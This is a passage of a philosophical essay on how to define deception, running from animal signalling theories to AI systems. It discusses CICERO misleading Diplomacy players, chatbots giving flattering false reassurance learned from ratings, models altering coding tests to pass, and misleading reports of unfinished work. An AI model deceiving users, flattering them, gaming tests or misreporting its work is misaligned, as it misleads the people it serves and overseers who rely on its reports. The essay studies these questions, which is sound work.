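Mele supports the second condition with psychological experiments, including one by Ziva Kunda from 1987. Kunda gave 75 female and 86 male undergraduates an article that linked caffeine to a breast disease in women, then asked them to rate on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than the light ones. When Kunda described the danger as fairly modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

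Mele suggests that the heavy consumers may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully, and that neither explanation requires an intention to deceive themselves. This seems right, though the experiment shows biased judgment more clearly than self-deception, because someone can be too sceptical about an article without having a false belief.

Philosophers who think self-deception involves an intention, such as Talbott, ask why a motive biases people on some occasions but not on others. Mele's example is Don, an academic who persuades himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Earlier, Don may have wanted just as much to believe that the article was ready to submit, yet he kept revising it. An intention to deceive himself about the rejection would explain the difference. Mele replies that something must explain why Don formed this intention on only one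 occasion, and that the same thing might explain the bias directly. For example, Don may have been very anxious not to submit an unfinished article, but much less anxious about misjudging the journal's decision.

Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose. In another of his examples, Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, expecting to forget that this was untrue and to believe it when he rereads it. In a commentary published with Mele's article, Robert Audi calls this self-caused deception rather than self-deception. He thinks self-deceivers sincerely affirm one thing while knowing or correctly believing the opposite at some level. Kent Bach, in another commentary, objects that a biased judgment made once is not enough for self-deception. In his view, the man whose wife is having an affair is self-deceived only if the thought of the affair keeps threatening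 to come to mind and he keeps avoiding it.

Other critics think that Mele's way of avoiding the puzzles creates serious problems of its own. According to *Self-deception as omission*, a good account should be psychologically plausible and also treat self-deception as intentional, so that the self-deceiver is responsible for it. Krstić objects that if the false belief is only a by-product of what the person does, it is an error, and nothing in self-deception deserves to be called deception. In *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, Wehofsits (2023) accepts that accounts like Mele's avoid the paradoxes, but argues that they leave conceptual tensions in cases where a person's self-deception and her deception of others support each other.

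Self-deception gives the broad notion only limited support. Mahon lists Barnes among the philosophers who require intent for deceiving others, while Krstić counts her, with Mele, among those who think that people deceive themselves unintentionally. These two positions are consistent if "self-deception" need not be taken literally. Even if self-deception is literally deception, it does not resemble Steffi's errors very closely. The husband's wish to believe that his wife is faithful protects his false belief, whereas no wish of Steffi's or Paul's made Paul think of the wrong Lewis. So the argument is a better reason to accept that motivated deception can be unintended than to count honest mistakes as deception.

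### The five cases without an intent requirement

All five cases in which a user comes to believe the deadline is 13 October are deception under the dictionary definition, though in some it is less obvious who the deceiver is.

Case A is deception under both the broad and the narrow notion. Case B is mistaken deception, like Mele's remark about the keys, and case E is inadvertent deception.

The dictionary definition covers Case C, although the case is neither mistaken nor inadvertent deception. The definition requires only that something cause the false belief, and the model's answer did. D7 seems to require that the deceiver be a person. The operator could fill that role, because he caused the belief by running the chatbot, though less directly than Steffi caused Paul's.

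Case D also counts, because the reassuring answer caused the late voter's false belief, whatever the developers wanted. As in motivated self-deception, the error tends toward what someone would like to hear. But the dictionary definition treats case D the same as case B, where the error could just as easily have been a date that was too early.

The dictionary definition is least convincing in its verdict on case E. Suppose one chatbot mentions only in a footnote that its date is for online registration, while another says so in its first sentence, and each has a hurried user who misreads the answer. If both answers caused a false belief, both are deception under this definition. A defender could say that the second user's carelessness, rather than the answer, caused his error. She would then need to explain when an answer causes a misunderstanding and when it merely precedes one.

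D7 is broader still because of its negative forms. A chatbot that declines to answer questions about voting may leave a user without a true belief about the deadline. If the operator allows this by having the chatbot decline, the refusal is deception under D7, even if the operator chose it to avoid giving anyone a wrong date.

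## Definitions that replace intent with function or benefit

Biologists say that many animals deceive one another, although few of these animals could intend to cause a false belief. A standard example is the firefly genus *Photuris*. Males of another genus, *Photinus*, flash as they fly and land to mate if a *Photinus* female answers with the right flash. A *Photuris* female may imitate that answer and eat the male when he lands.

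The male's error is not accidental, since the imitation feeds the females who produce it, and this helps explain why they do it. This suggests that a definition of deception could exclude accidents without requiring intent. Whether a false belief counted would depend on why the misleading behaviour occurs. Philosophers have developed versions based on benefit to the sender, exploitation of the receiver, and function.

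### Benefit to the sender

Most of the recent debate starts from Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). Skyrms studies games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who cannot observe it. The receiver then chooses an act, and the payoffs to both depend on the act and the state. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, summarise his view of deception in three conditions:

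- The sender sends the receiver a signal.
- The signal misleads the receiver.
- The sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

This definition uses benefit, where D1 uses intent, to distinguish deception from accidental error. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, selection or learning reinforces it, so the receiver's error is not just bad luck. Steffi gained nothing from Paul's mistakes, so neither mistake counts as deception.

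Skyrms also requires that the sender mislead systematically and leave the receiver worse off. Fallis and Lewis reject the condition that the receiver be worse off, because it would exclude white lies told for the receiver's good and doesn't explain why the sender misleads anyone.

Fallis and Lewis also think Skyrms tests for benefit in the wrong way. He compares the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, instead of the 0 she would get if the receiver knew the truth. But an uninformative signal would earn her 12. The misleading signal earns less than her average payoff in that state, which is 4.5, so selection would gradually reduce her use of it. The signal passes Skyrms's test, yet it could still be an accident that she sends it. They therefore want a benefit that helps to keep the signal in use,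 though they admit that they cannot yet say exactly which benefits do.

### When a signal misleads

The second condition also needs explaining, because a signal can improve some of the receiver's credences while making others worse. (A firefly may not have credences in any real sense. Skyrms speaks only of probabilities from the receiver's standpoint.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a *Photinus* male starts with a credence of 0.2 that a mate is below him, 0.1 that a predator is, and 0.7 that nobody is. A mate flashes with probability 0.9, a predator with probability 0.3, and an empty patch of grass never does. The male then sees a flash. Multiplying each starting credence by the probability of a flash gives 0.18 for a mate, 0.03 for a predator and 0 for nobody. Dividing each by their total, 0.21, gives new credences of 6/7 for a mate and 1/7 for a predator.

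Suppose a predator sent the flash. The male's credence that a predator sent it has risen from 0.10 to about 0.14, but his credence that a mate sent it has risen from 0.20 to about 0.86. It is not obvious whether the flash has made his beliefs more or less accurate overall.

On Skyrms's definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The firefly's flash does so because it raises the probability that a mate is present. Fallis and Lewis reply that this definition is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a spectator turns over the third cup and finds it empty. Her credences go from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. By Skyrms's definition she has received misinformation, because she is now more confident in one wrong cup, even though she has only learned that the third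 cup is empty.

The definition can also count a change and its exact reversal as misinformation. Suppose the ball is under the first of three cups. If the spectator's credences shift from 1/3 for each cup to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, she becomes more confident in the false belief that the ball is under the second cup. If they shift back, she becomes more confident in the false belief that it is under the third.

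Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's credences less accurate as a whole. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier rule, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its state (1 for the true state, 0 for each false one). Before the flash, the male's inaccuracy is 0.2² + 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.34. Afterwards it is (6/7)² + (6/7)² + 0², or about 1.47, so by this measure the flash has misled him.

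Another measure, the logarithmic rule, depends only on the credence in the true state. That credence went up, so by this measure the flash made him more accurate. Fallis and Lewis note that specialists have not settled which measure is right, and they take no side. They rely on cases where the proposed measures agree, but here the measures disagree. A definition of deception that uses the term "misinformation" therefore has to explain it, since the same change in credences can count as misinformation in one sense and not in another.

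The verdict also depends on how often predators flash. The other numbers in the table are the same, again assuming that a predator is below. Before any flash, the male's inaccuracy is 1.34.

| Probability that a predator flashes | Credence in a mate after a flash | Credence in a predator after a flash | Brier inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.47 |
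| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Both rules imply that the flash misleads the male when predators seldom imitate it, but not when predators flash as often as mates do. In the second case, he can learn from the flash only that a mate or a predator is there, and a mate is still twice as likely as a predator.

Fallis and Lewis accept this consequence for real fireflies. In their view, the imitation misled males at first, but it no longer misleads or deceives them once the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. They call the predator's behaviour sneaky rather than deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this position to that of a business executive who wonders whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

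The comparison makes the firefly's position look better than it is, because the male does not know which kind of female has flashed. Even in the last row, his credence that a mate is present more than triples when there is none, which leads him to fly down and be eaten. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their verdict. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

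### Exploitation of the receiver

A different way to get the firefly right is to look at why the male responds. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, defines a signal as biologically deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- (a) In the actual situation, the signal brings about some behaviour in the receiver.
- (b) It does so not because the behaviour benefits receivers in this situation, but because it benefits them in a different one, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint.
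- (c) The sender sends it as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass from one generation to the next.
- (d) Selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behaviour in the actual situation.

*Photinus* males fly down to such flashes because this leads them to mates. A predator's flash raises the probability that a mate is present, and selection has maintained the imitation because it draws males down. All three rows of the table meet the probability condition, so there is no need to choose a measure of accuracy or determine whether the fireflies have reached equilibrium.

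Condition (b) also keeps ambiguous signals from counting as deception. Suppose a species has one alarm call for two predators, and the same escape works against both. The call raises the probability of the predator that is absent, so it carries misinformation in Skyrms's sense. But the listeners' response benefits them whichever predator is coming, so the caller is not exploiting a habit that evolved for some other situation.

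Under Birch's definition, a signal can be deceptive even if it benefits the receiver and not the sender. His example is the southern pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa. Adults purr when they feed their young, who learn to associate the call with food by 14 days old. Around the time the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the predator. Birch thinks this is probably deception for the fledglings' own good, like a white lie. He leaves open whether it is altruistic in the biologist's sense, since nobody has shown that it leaves the caller worse off over its lifetime.

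Birch offers his definition as a technical term for behavioural ecology. He judges it by whether it leads biologists to ask useful questions, and gives little weight to what people ordinarily call deception. The definition can therefore work well for babblers and fireflies even if a person who meets the same conditions has not deceived anyone in the ordinary sense.

### Function

*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) offers a more ambitious proposal, a single definition that covers both animals and people. On this definition, a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation, or of preventing someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it does lead to misinformation. The definition refers to states rather than signals so that it includes camouflage. For example, a sea dragon that looks like seaweed deceives predators without signalling to them.

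In function-based definitions, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The explanation is usually natural selection for living things and somebody's intention for tools. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws, even if nobody ever uses it, because its maker intended it for that.

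This lets Artiga and Paternotte treat intended deception as one case of a wider kind. In their view, Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of producing a false belief because Clinton intended it to. A monkey's false alarm can have the same function if selection favoured such alarms because they scared off rivals. A monkey that mistakes something for a predator and raises the alarm misinforms the others just as much, but this is an error rather than deception. Monkeys have that call because it often enough warned them of real predators. The same reasoning excludes Mele's mistake about his son's keys, since the function of telling people where things are is to inform them.

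Like Birch, Artiga and Paternotte do not require that the deceiver benefit. People sometimes tell lies that help the hearer but leave the liar worse off, or spread spiteful rumours that damage their own reputation as well as the victim's. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives in these ways and had to invent examples, but Birch's babblers may be a real case.

They deliberately leave the meaning of "misinformation" open, and Birch objects that the choice of definition matters. If they adopt Skyrms's definition, the alarm call for two predators may count as deceptive, because raising the probability of both could be part of its function. They could avoid this by measuring overall accuracy, but they would then face the problem of the firefly at equilibrium. *Deception as Mimicry* treats deception as a kind of mimicry and replies to Birch's objections and to those that Fallis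 and Lewis raised in 2021.

### Deceptive but not deceitful people

Krstić applies the functional approach to human behaviour in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*. He gives four conditions for a behaviour to be deceptive:

1. The behaviour has some result, usually a beneficial one.
2. It produces this result by misleading.
3. It has the function of misleading.
4. Partly because of that function, it contributes to misleading someone.

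Only the last two conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. The first two explain why the deceiver behaves this way. For example, a western hog-nosed snake plays dead, which misleads predators into leaving it alone. If it also fools an animal that was never a threat, it has deceived that animal without gaining anything. Conversely, someone who sees through a swindler's story may send him ten dollars out of pity, in which case he gets his result without deceiving her.

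Because the result is separate from the function, a person can want the result without realising that it depends on misleading anyone. Krstić calls a person deceptive if the function of her behaviour is to mislead, and deceitful if she intends to mislead. The firefly is deceptive but not deceitful, and he argues that the same is often true of people.

One of his examples is Penniless, who has spent years looking for an academic job. He follows the common advice not to be himself in interviews and presents himself as a calm, confident professional. He is thinking about getting the job, not about misleading the committee. But the advice works because committees prefer confident candidates to desperate ones.

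An obvious objection is that Penniless knows he is putting on an act and so obliquely intends the committee's false belief. Krstić replies that some candidates may not realise what they are doing. That may be true, but it seems difficult to adopt a false persona without noticing, and most people who follow the advice probably have some idea of its effect.

Belladonna is a better example. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of this poisonous plant to widen their pupils, because people thought large, dark eyes were beautiful. Krstić cites modern research suggesting that men find large pupils attractive because pupils widen with sexual arousal. If so, the women looked more attractive by giving a false impression of arousal. They could not have intended this impression, even obliquely, because they did not know why large pupils were attractive.

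However, the example works only if the explanation of the attraction is correct, and Krstić presents it only as plausible. The admirers must also have formed a false belief, or at least a less accurate credence, since that is what he means by misleading. If large pupils made men feel attracted without affecting what they thought about the women's feelings, then belladonna influenced the men but did not mislead them.

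Krstić also describes deceit as a kind of deceptiveness. This is hard to reconcile with his view that Carl, the player who has to say yes to everything, obliquely intends to mislead Alison. That intention makes Carl deceitful, but misleading Alison does not seem to be the function of his answer, which only had to satisfy the rules of the game. Krstić would have to say either that an oblique intention is enough to give behaviour a function or that some deceit is not functionally deceptive.

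### The charge of circularity

Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular. He uses Penniless and the Venetian women to support the functional analysis, but he also uses the analysis to show that they deceive. A reader who thinks deception requires intent would deny that they deceive anyone, and so would see no reason to give up the requirement.

Krstić replies that the same verdicts follow from the other theories of biological deception. Penniless benefits systematically from a misleading signal, as Skyrms requires. He also exploits a habit of hiring committees that serves them well when candidates really are confident, as Birch requires. Krstić adds parallels from nature, such as monarch butterflies that contain no poison but look just like those that do.

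This shows that the verdicts do not depend on his own analysis, but they could still be wrong. All of these theories define deception without intent so that they can cover animals that may have no intentions. Someone who thinks that human deception requires intent can accept each theory as an account of deception in fireflies. Birch's theory gives the verdicts especially little support, because he does not claim to describe the ordinary concept.

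Krstić's other evidence is more independent. He observes that people feel tricked when they discover that someone was wearing heavy but undetectable makeup or putting on an act on a first date, even if that person meant no harm. But this reaction may reflect a suspicion that the person knew what they were doing. It would support the functional analysis only if people still felt deceived after learning that the person did not know what they were doing.

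Systematic misleading differs from an honest mistake, whether or not anyone intends it, because something about the misleading itself keeps it going. Someone who thinks deception requires intent can accept this distinction and still refuse to call unintended cases deception.

### Functions of new behaviour

Functions depend on history, so it is hard to assign one to new behaviour. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They would not call this deception yet, because the effect of the misuse does not explain why these animals do it. In their view, it is more like a collective error.

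By this reasoning, the first *Photuris* female to attract a male with the wrong flash did not deceive him, though her descendants deceive males when they do the same. Fallis and Lewis's original account gives nearly the opposite results. It counts the early imitation as deceptive, because the males' credences became less accurate and the meals reinforced the behaviour, but it does not count the imitation as deceptive at equilibrium. Neither account's result is very natural, since the male makes the same mistake throughout.

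Even a recent behaviour can have a function. Artiga and Paternotte adopt Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functions depend on what has recently maintained a trait, though they concede that there is no principled way to decide what counts as recent. Krstić relies on Justin Garson's theory, on which learning can also create functions. Suppose a clerk gets into the habit of telling callers that they have plenty of time to register, because callers who believe it hang up quickly. Within a few weeks, the habit could have the function of misleading callers, even if she has never thought about why it works. If someone intends a behaviour to mislead, it has that function from the start.

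A functional definition must also specify which effect is the function. As Krstić presents Garson's theory, a thing's function is the most immediate of the effects that explain it. The heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a further result. Similarly, Krstić says that the function of playing dead is to mislead, and that deterring predators is a result. But a firefly's imitation flash stimulates the male's eyes before it misleads him. That stimulation also helps explain why the imitation works, so immediacy alone does not single out misleading as the function.

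### The five cases by function and benefit

These accounts are about animals and people, and AI researchers have written their own functional definitions. But the general approach already distinguishes the five ways a chatbot's user might come to believe that the deadline is 13 October.

On Artiga and Paternotte's account, Case A is deception from the first wrong answer, because the operator's intention gives the answer its function. It is also deception on the sender-benefit view if the operator gains from the voters' mistake. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that their framework may miss intended deception that doesn't benefit the deceiver. Birch's conditions fit a single instruction poorly, because the instruction has no history of selection.

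On the functional account, Case B is an error, because the purpose of the database is to supply correct dates. It is still an error if someone at the company learns that the database is out of date and leaves it running to save money. The company saves money by skipping the update, and would save just as much if no user believed the old date. A narrow notion that includes oblique intention could count that person as a deceiver, so in this case it is broader than the functional account.

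In case E, the answer's function is to inform people about online registration, and a careless reading does not change that. But suppose the operator tries several wordings and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints. If it produces fewer complaints because late postal voters misread it and leave satisfied, the misreading helps explain why the operator still uses it. The answer might then be deceptive even though it is true and the operator has never noticed the ambiguity.

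Case C is probably an error too. The model learned to produce likely continuations, and a plausible but false date seems to be a by-product of that. It would be less clearly an error if human raters had rewarded the model's confident guesses during training because they mistook them for knowledge.

That possibility is close to case D, where training rewarded answers that users like. Whether the model's false reassurance has the function of misleading late voters depends on why reassuring answers earned approval.

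Suppose first that nearly everyone who rated the answers still had time to register. The model told them so, they were pleased, and training strengthened its habit of reassuring people. The model then also reassured voters who had missed the deadline. These false answers are like a monkey's mistaken alarm, because the habit exists because of the times when the reassurance was accurate.

Suppose instead that many of the raters had already missed the deadline. Because they believed a false answer that gave them another week, they preferred it to the true one, and training made the false dates more frequent. All four of Krstić's conditions then seem to hold: the answer gained approval, it did so by misleading, training retained it for that reason, and it now misleads a late voter.

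The developers could test which explanation is right by showing some raters the official deadline. If 80 out of 100 late raters approve of the false date when they don't know the real one, but only 10 out of 100 approve after seeing it, the approval depended mostly on the false belief. If 80 still approve, they probably liked something else about the answer, such as its friendly tone, and misleading them did not earn the reward.

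Actual training could easily combine the two histories, and then whether the behaviour counts as deceptive depends on how one describes what the model learned. Approval for reassuring voters in general may have come mostly from honest reassurance, whereas approval for reassuring late voters came only from misleading them. The firefly does not raise this problem, because a *Photuris* female's imitation of the *Photinus* flash never truly signals a *Photinus* mate. None of the functional accounts specifies how much of a behaviour's history must involve misleading before misleading becomes its function.

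We may be able to reach a verdict sooner on the sender-benefit view, because it depends on whether misleading users now brings a benefit that reinforces the behavior. Even if the false reassurance began as an error, the company may keep the model in use because users like it, or train its successor on their ratings. If late voters' mistaken relief contributes to those ratings, the benefit has begun to reinforce the false answers. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the same process could eventually give those answers the function of misleading.

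## Whether an AI system can meet the intent requirement

D1 to D4 can apply to the people who build or run a chatbot. They could also apply to the model itself, but only if it can have beliefs and intentions. To deceive a user under D1, the model would have to believe that 13 October is the wrong deadline and intend her to believe that it is right. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs or intentions, and about what would count as evidence. Some have responded by defining intent in terms of behaviour, and others by leaving it out of the definition of deception. Another proposal is to reserve a stricter term for the most worrying cases.

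### Beliefs and intentions in language models

Philosophers disagree about what belief is, even in people. Interpretationists hold that someone believes a claim if attributing that belief to her, along with certain desires, best explains what she does. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the claim and plays a certain role, such as keeping track of the truth. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* divides the arguments about language models the same way.

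On the interpretationist side, Goldstein and Lederman argue that beliefs and desires explain a chatbot's behaviour better than a description of its calculations does. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, make a similar case using CICERO, Meta's program for playing *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. These messages make sense together if CICERO was trying to mislead England.

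Another of their examples is less convincing. After a ten-minute breakdown, CICERO told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute this message to the goal of winning the player's trust. But CICERO had learned from messages written by people, who often give such excuses, so imitation would explain the message just as well.

Two broader objections also appeal to imitation. Shanahan and colleagues compare language models to role-players, which suggests that any beliefs and desires belong to the character, not the model. Bender and colleagues call the models "stochastic parrots" that repeat language patterns without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt a deceptive role, and that even a parrot's words can give people false beliefs. These replies are good reasons to worry about a model's effects, but they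 would be equally good if no model had intentions, so they do little to show that a model can meet the intent requirement.

Representationalists look for evidence inside the model. In a common type of experiment, researchers give a model many true and false statements and record its activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers produce. They then train a simpler program, called a probe, to identify the true statements from the activations. If a probe showed that a model represented "the deadline is 6 October" as true while it told a user the deadline was 13 October, this would be some evidence that the model met D1's condition about what the deceiver believes.

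But the probe might be detecting something that tends to accompany truth, such as social acceptability. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for counting a representation as a belief. It should be accurate where the model answers competently, cohere with the model's other representations, take a similar form across different subjects, and help to produce the model's answers. The last standard is especially important for deception, because if the correct date played no part in producing the wrong answer, finding it inside the model would show only that the information was there. Even a representation that met all four standards would not show that the model intended anything.

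### Intent as the reason for a choice

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the intent requirement but define intent by behaviour. They start from Carson's definition, D2, and call their own definitions "functional" in the sense that they depend on what an agent does. Artiga and Paternotte's account is functional in a different sense, because it depends on why a behaviour exists. A structural causal game models which variables affect which, including the players' decisions and payoffs, so it can show what a player would have done in different circumstances.

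In the main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. The defender either defends or retreats. The attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The defender earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

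| Defender's type and action | Payoff if attacked | Payoff if not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. Since both types defend, the attacker learns nothing from seeing the defender defend, and his credence that the defender is strong stays at 0.9. On average, holding back earns him 0.9 and attacking earns him 0.1, so he holds back. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

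Ward and colleagues say that one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The first agent intends to bring about the second agent's decision.
- The second agent believes the claim, and it is false.
- The first agent does not believe the claim.

An agent intends an effect if the effect is the reason for its choice. The test is whether it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been certain. For example, a weak defender might choose to defend when facing a possible attacker. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would earn 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to stop the attack.

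An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. The attacker holds back, as he would if he knew the defender was strong, and he would have attacked had he known it was weak. So he believes it is strong. The weak defender does not believe it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so the weak defender deceives the attacker.

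Changing one payoff shows how the definition excludes side effects. Suppose a weak defender earns its extra 1 for defending rather than for retreating, perhaps because it values its honour. It would then defend even if the attacker were never going to attack, because it would earn 3 by defending and 2 by retreating. The attacker's false belief still protects the defender, which may foresee this, but that is not why it defends. Similarly, Carl in *Yes Man* would have said yes to Alison however she was going to respond. The definition therefore excludes deception by oblique intention.

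Two other examples resemble Steffi's errors. In one, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise distorts the message and a second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine does not intend the resulting decision. In the other, a tennis umpire whose observations are 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. He intends the player to accept the call, but he believes it himself, so he does not deceive her.

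However, acting as though something were true is a loose test of belief. A homeowner who buys fire insurance does what she would do if she knew her house was going to burn down, and she wouldn't buy it if she knew the house was not. By this test, she believes that it will burn down. The test can also fail for the attacker. If attacking a weak defender were worth 10 instead of 1, then attacking a defender who always defends would yield 1 on average, against 0.9 for holding back. He would attack, and so count as believing that the defender was weak, although his credence in this was only 0.1.

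Ward and colleagues knowingly equate belief with acceptance, which means acting as though one were certain. They argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other, but acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

It is also unclear whether the weak defender causes the attacker's false belief, though the second condition as stated does not require this. The attacker's credence was 0.9 before he saw anything, and it did not change. On Fallis and Lewis's original account, the defender has not misled him, because the attacker's credences have become no less accurate. D3 fits the case better, since the attacker would have given up his false belief if the defender had retreated.

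The definition is harder to apply to a language model than to this game, where the rules set the payoffs. Someone must first work out the model's goals, and different goals may explain the same answers. Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. Their definition makes the intent requirement more precise, but it can still be difficult to check whether a particular chatbot meets it.

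### Definitions that leave intent out

Park and colleagues count an AI system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth", even if it has no literal beliefs or goals. For example, the poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding, which helped it win.

The scope of this definition depends on how one reads "in pursuit of". Park and colleagues set aside confabulations, which are false information that a chatbot makes up. Yet they count it as deception when a model, because it learned to imitate text, repeats a common misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis. The reader's false belief does not help the model imitate text. Unlike a bluff, which fails if the other player sees through it, the imitation can succeed even if nobody believes the sentence.

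Imitation therefore fits the definition only if false beliefs can count when they arise while the system pursues something other than truth, even if they aren't a means to it. On that reading, many regular errors count as deception, since training seldom rewards truth alone. The stricter reading, on which false beliefs must be a means, seems closer to the intended meaning, because the paper describes its target as something more like manipulation.

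The survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, adapts theories of animal signalling. Its definition classifies a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action gives the sender an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- This belief conflicts with the sender's own belief.

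Chen and colleagues say that the definition does not presuppose mental states, but its last condition refers to what the sender believes. The definition also allows the receiver's belief to be true, as it was for Ibbieta's interrogators in Sartre's story. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as causing false beliefs, which is closer to ordinary usage.

The definition also requires a receiver with beliefs. Chen and colleagues count it as deception when a model passes a coding test by altering the test, and they allow the receiver to be an evaluation system. But a program that marks an answer as correct has a belief only in a very weak sense. It seems more natural to say that the model cheated, and that it deceived someone only if a person then trusted the mark.

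Chen and colleagues give more useful advice on separating deception from hallucination, the production of unfounded content. If a model invents a reference because it lacks information, they do not count this as deception, even if the invention happens to please the user. They look for three signs that a falsehood has become a strategy: it becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do in ways that benefit the system.

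Researchers can look for these signs without deciding whether a model has intentions. Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells users that a registration deadline is later than it really is. It makes this error with 3 out of 100 users who still have time to register, but with 40 out of 100 who have missed the deadline. If the late users also rate the false answers higher because they believe them, the error looks much less like a random gap in the model's information. Researchers must still say what counts as a benefit to the system, because good ratings may strengthen the behaviour in training while the money goes to the company.

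### A stricter definition of strategic deception

AI researchers often call it strategic deception when a system causes false beliefs as a means to a goal they attribute to it. Thormann argues that purely behavioural definitions are too broad to capture this. He criticises, among others, Dung's (2025) definition, under which a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because these beliefs further its goals.

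In Thormann's counterexample, Mary's phone shows that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. When John laughs at her for getting the day wrong, she shows him the phone so that he will stop, and he believes it. His false belief serves her goal, yet she has made an honest mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji might cite a forum post to convince a doubtful user.

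A defender of Dung's definition could reply that Mary's goal depends on John agreeing with her, not on his being wrong. But the same is true of the dealer who lies about the damaged car. The dealer differs from Mary in that he does not believe what he says. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more than its goals.

Thormann therefore defines two simpler kinds of state, g-beliefs and g-desires. Together, they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour, and design, training or selection must have given them this role. A thermostat qualifies in a very limited way. It g-believes that the room is at one temperature, g-desires another, and turns the heating on or off accordingly. A table does not qualify, because its behaviour is not flexible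 enough.

On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if:

- its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or prevents her from coming to believe the truth;
- it g-believes that the claim is false;
- it g-desires that she believe the claim, or that she not believe the truth;
- it g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect, and this state and the g-desire together cause the behaviour.

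This definition resembles D1, except that preventing a true belief also counts. A thermostat cannot strategically deceive anyone, because it has no states about what other agents believe. The definition also excludes an opossum that automatically plays dead. Sycophancy is excluded too if a model agrees with users only because training penalised disagreement, even though Park and colleagues list sycophancy as deception. Thormann concedes that his definition is inadequate for people, and for any AI system that has genuine beliefs and intentions.

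There is some evidence of such states in language models. Yang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. The four combinations produced distinguishable activations. In models capable of lying, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers when the models were told to lie. Replacing these activations with those from honest runs made the answers honest.

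This suggests that the activations helped cause the lies. But the researchers had told the models to lie, so the result provides little evidence about a model that misleads users without being told to. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a probe could also identify what a character in a story believed. As Thormann acknowledges, it remains unclear whether models represent how their own answers affect a user's beliefs, and whether such representations drive deceptive answers.

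He thinks the stricter category is worth having because a system that represents what people believe could adapt its falsehoods to those beliefs. It could tell one voter that the deadline was later than it really was, and give a different excuse to another who already had the official notice. A system with only a fixed habit of reassuring people would probably fail to convince the second voter.

### What developers measure

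OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of deception that do not require intent. One measures how often a model's final report on a coding task contains misleading claims, for example about actions the model did not complete or checks it did not make. In the other, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

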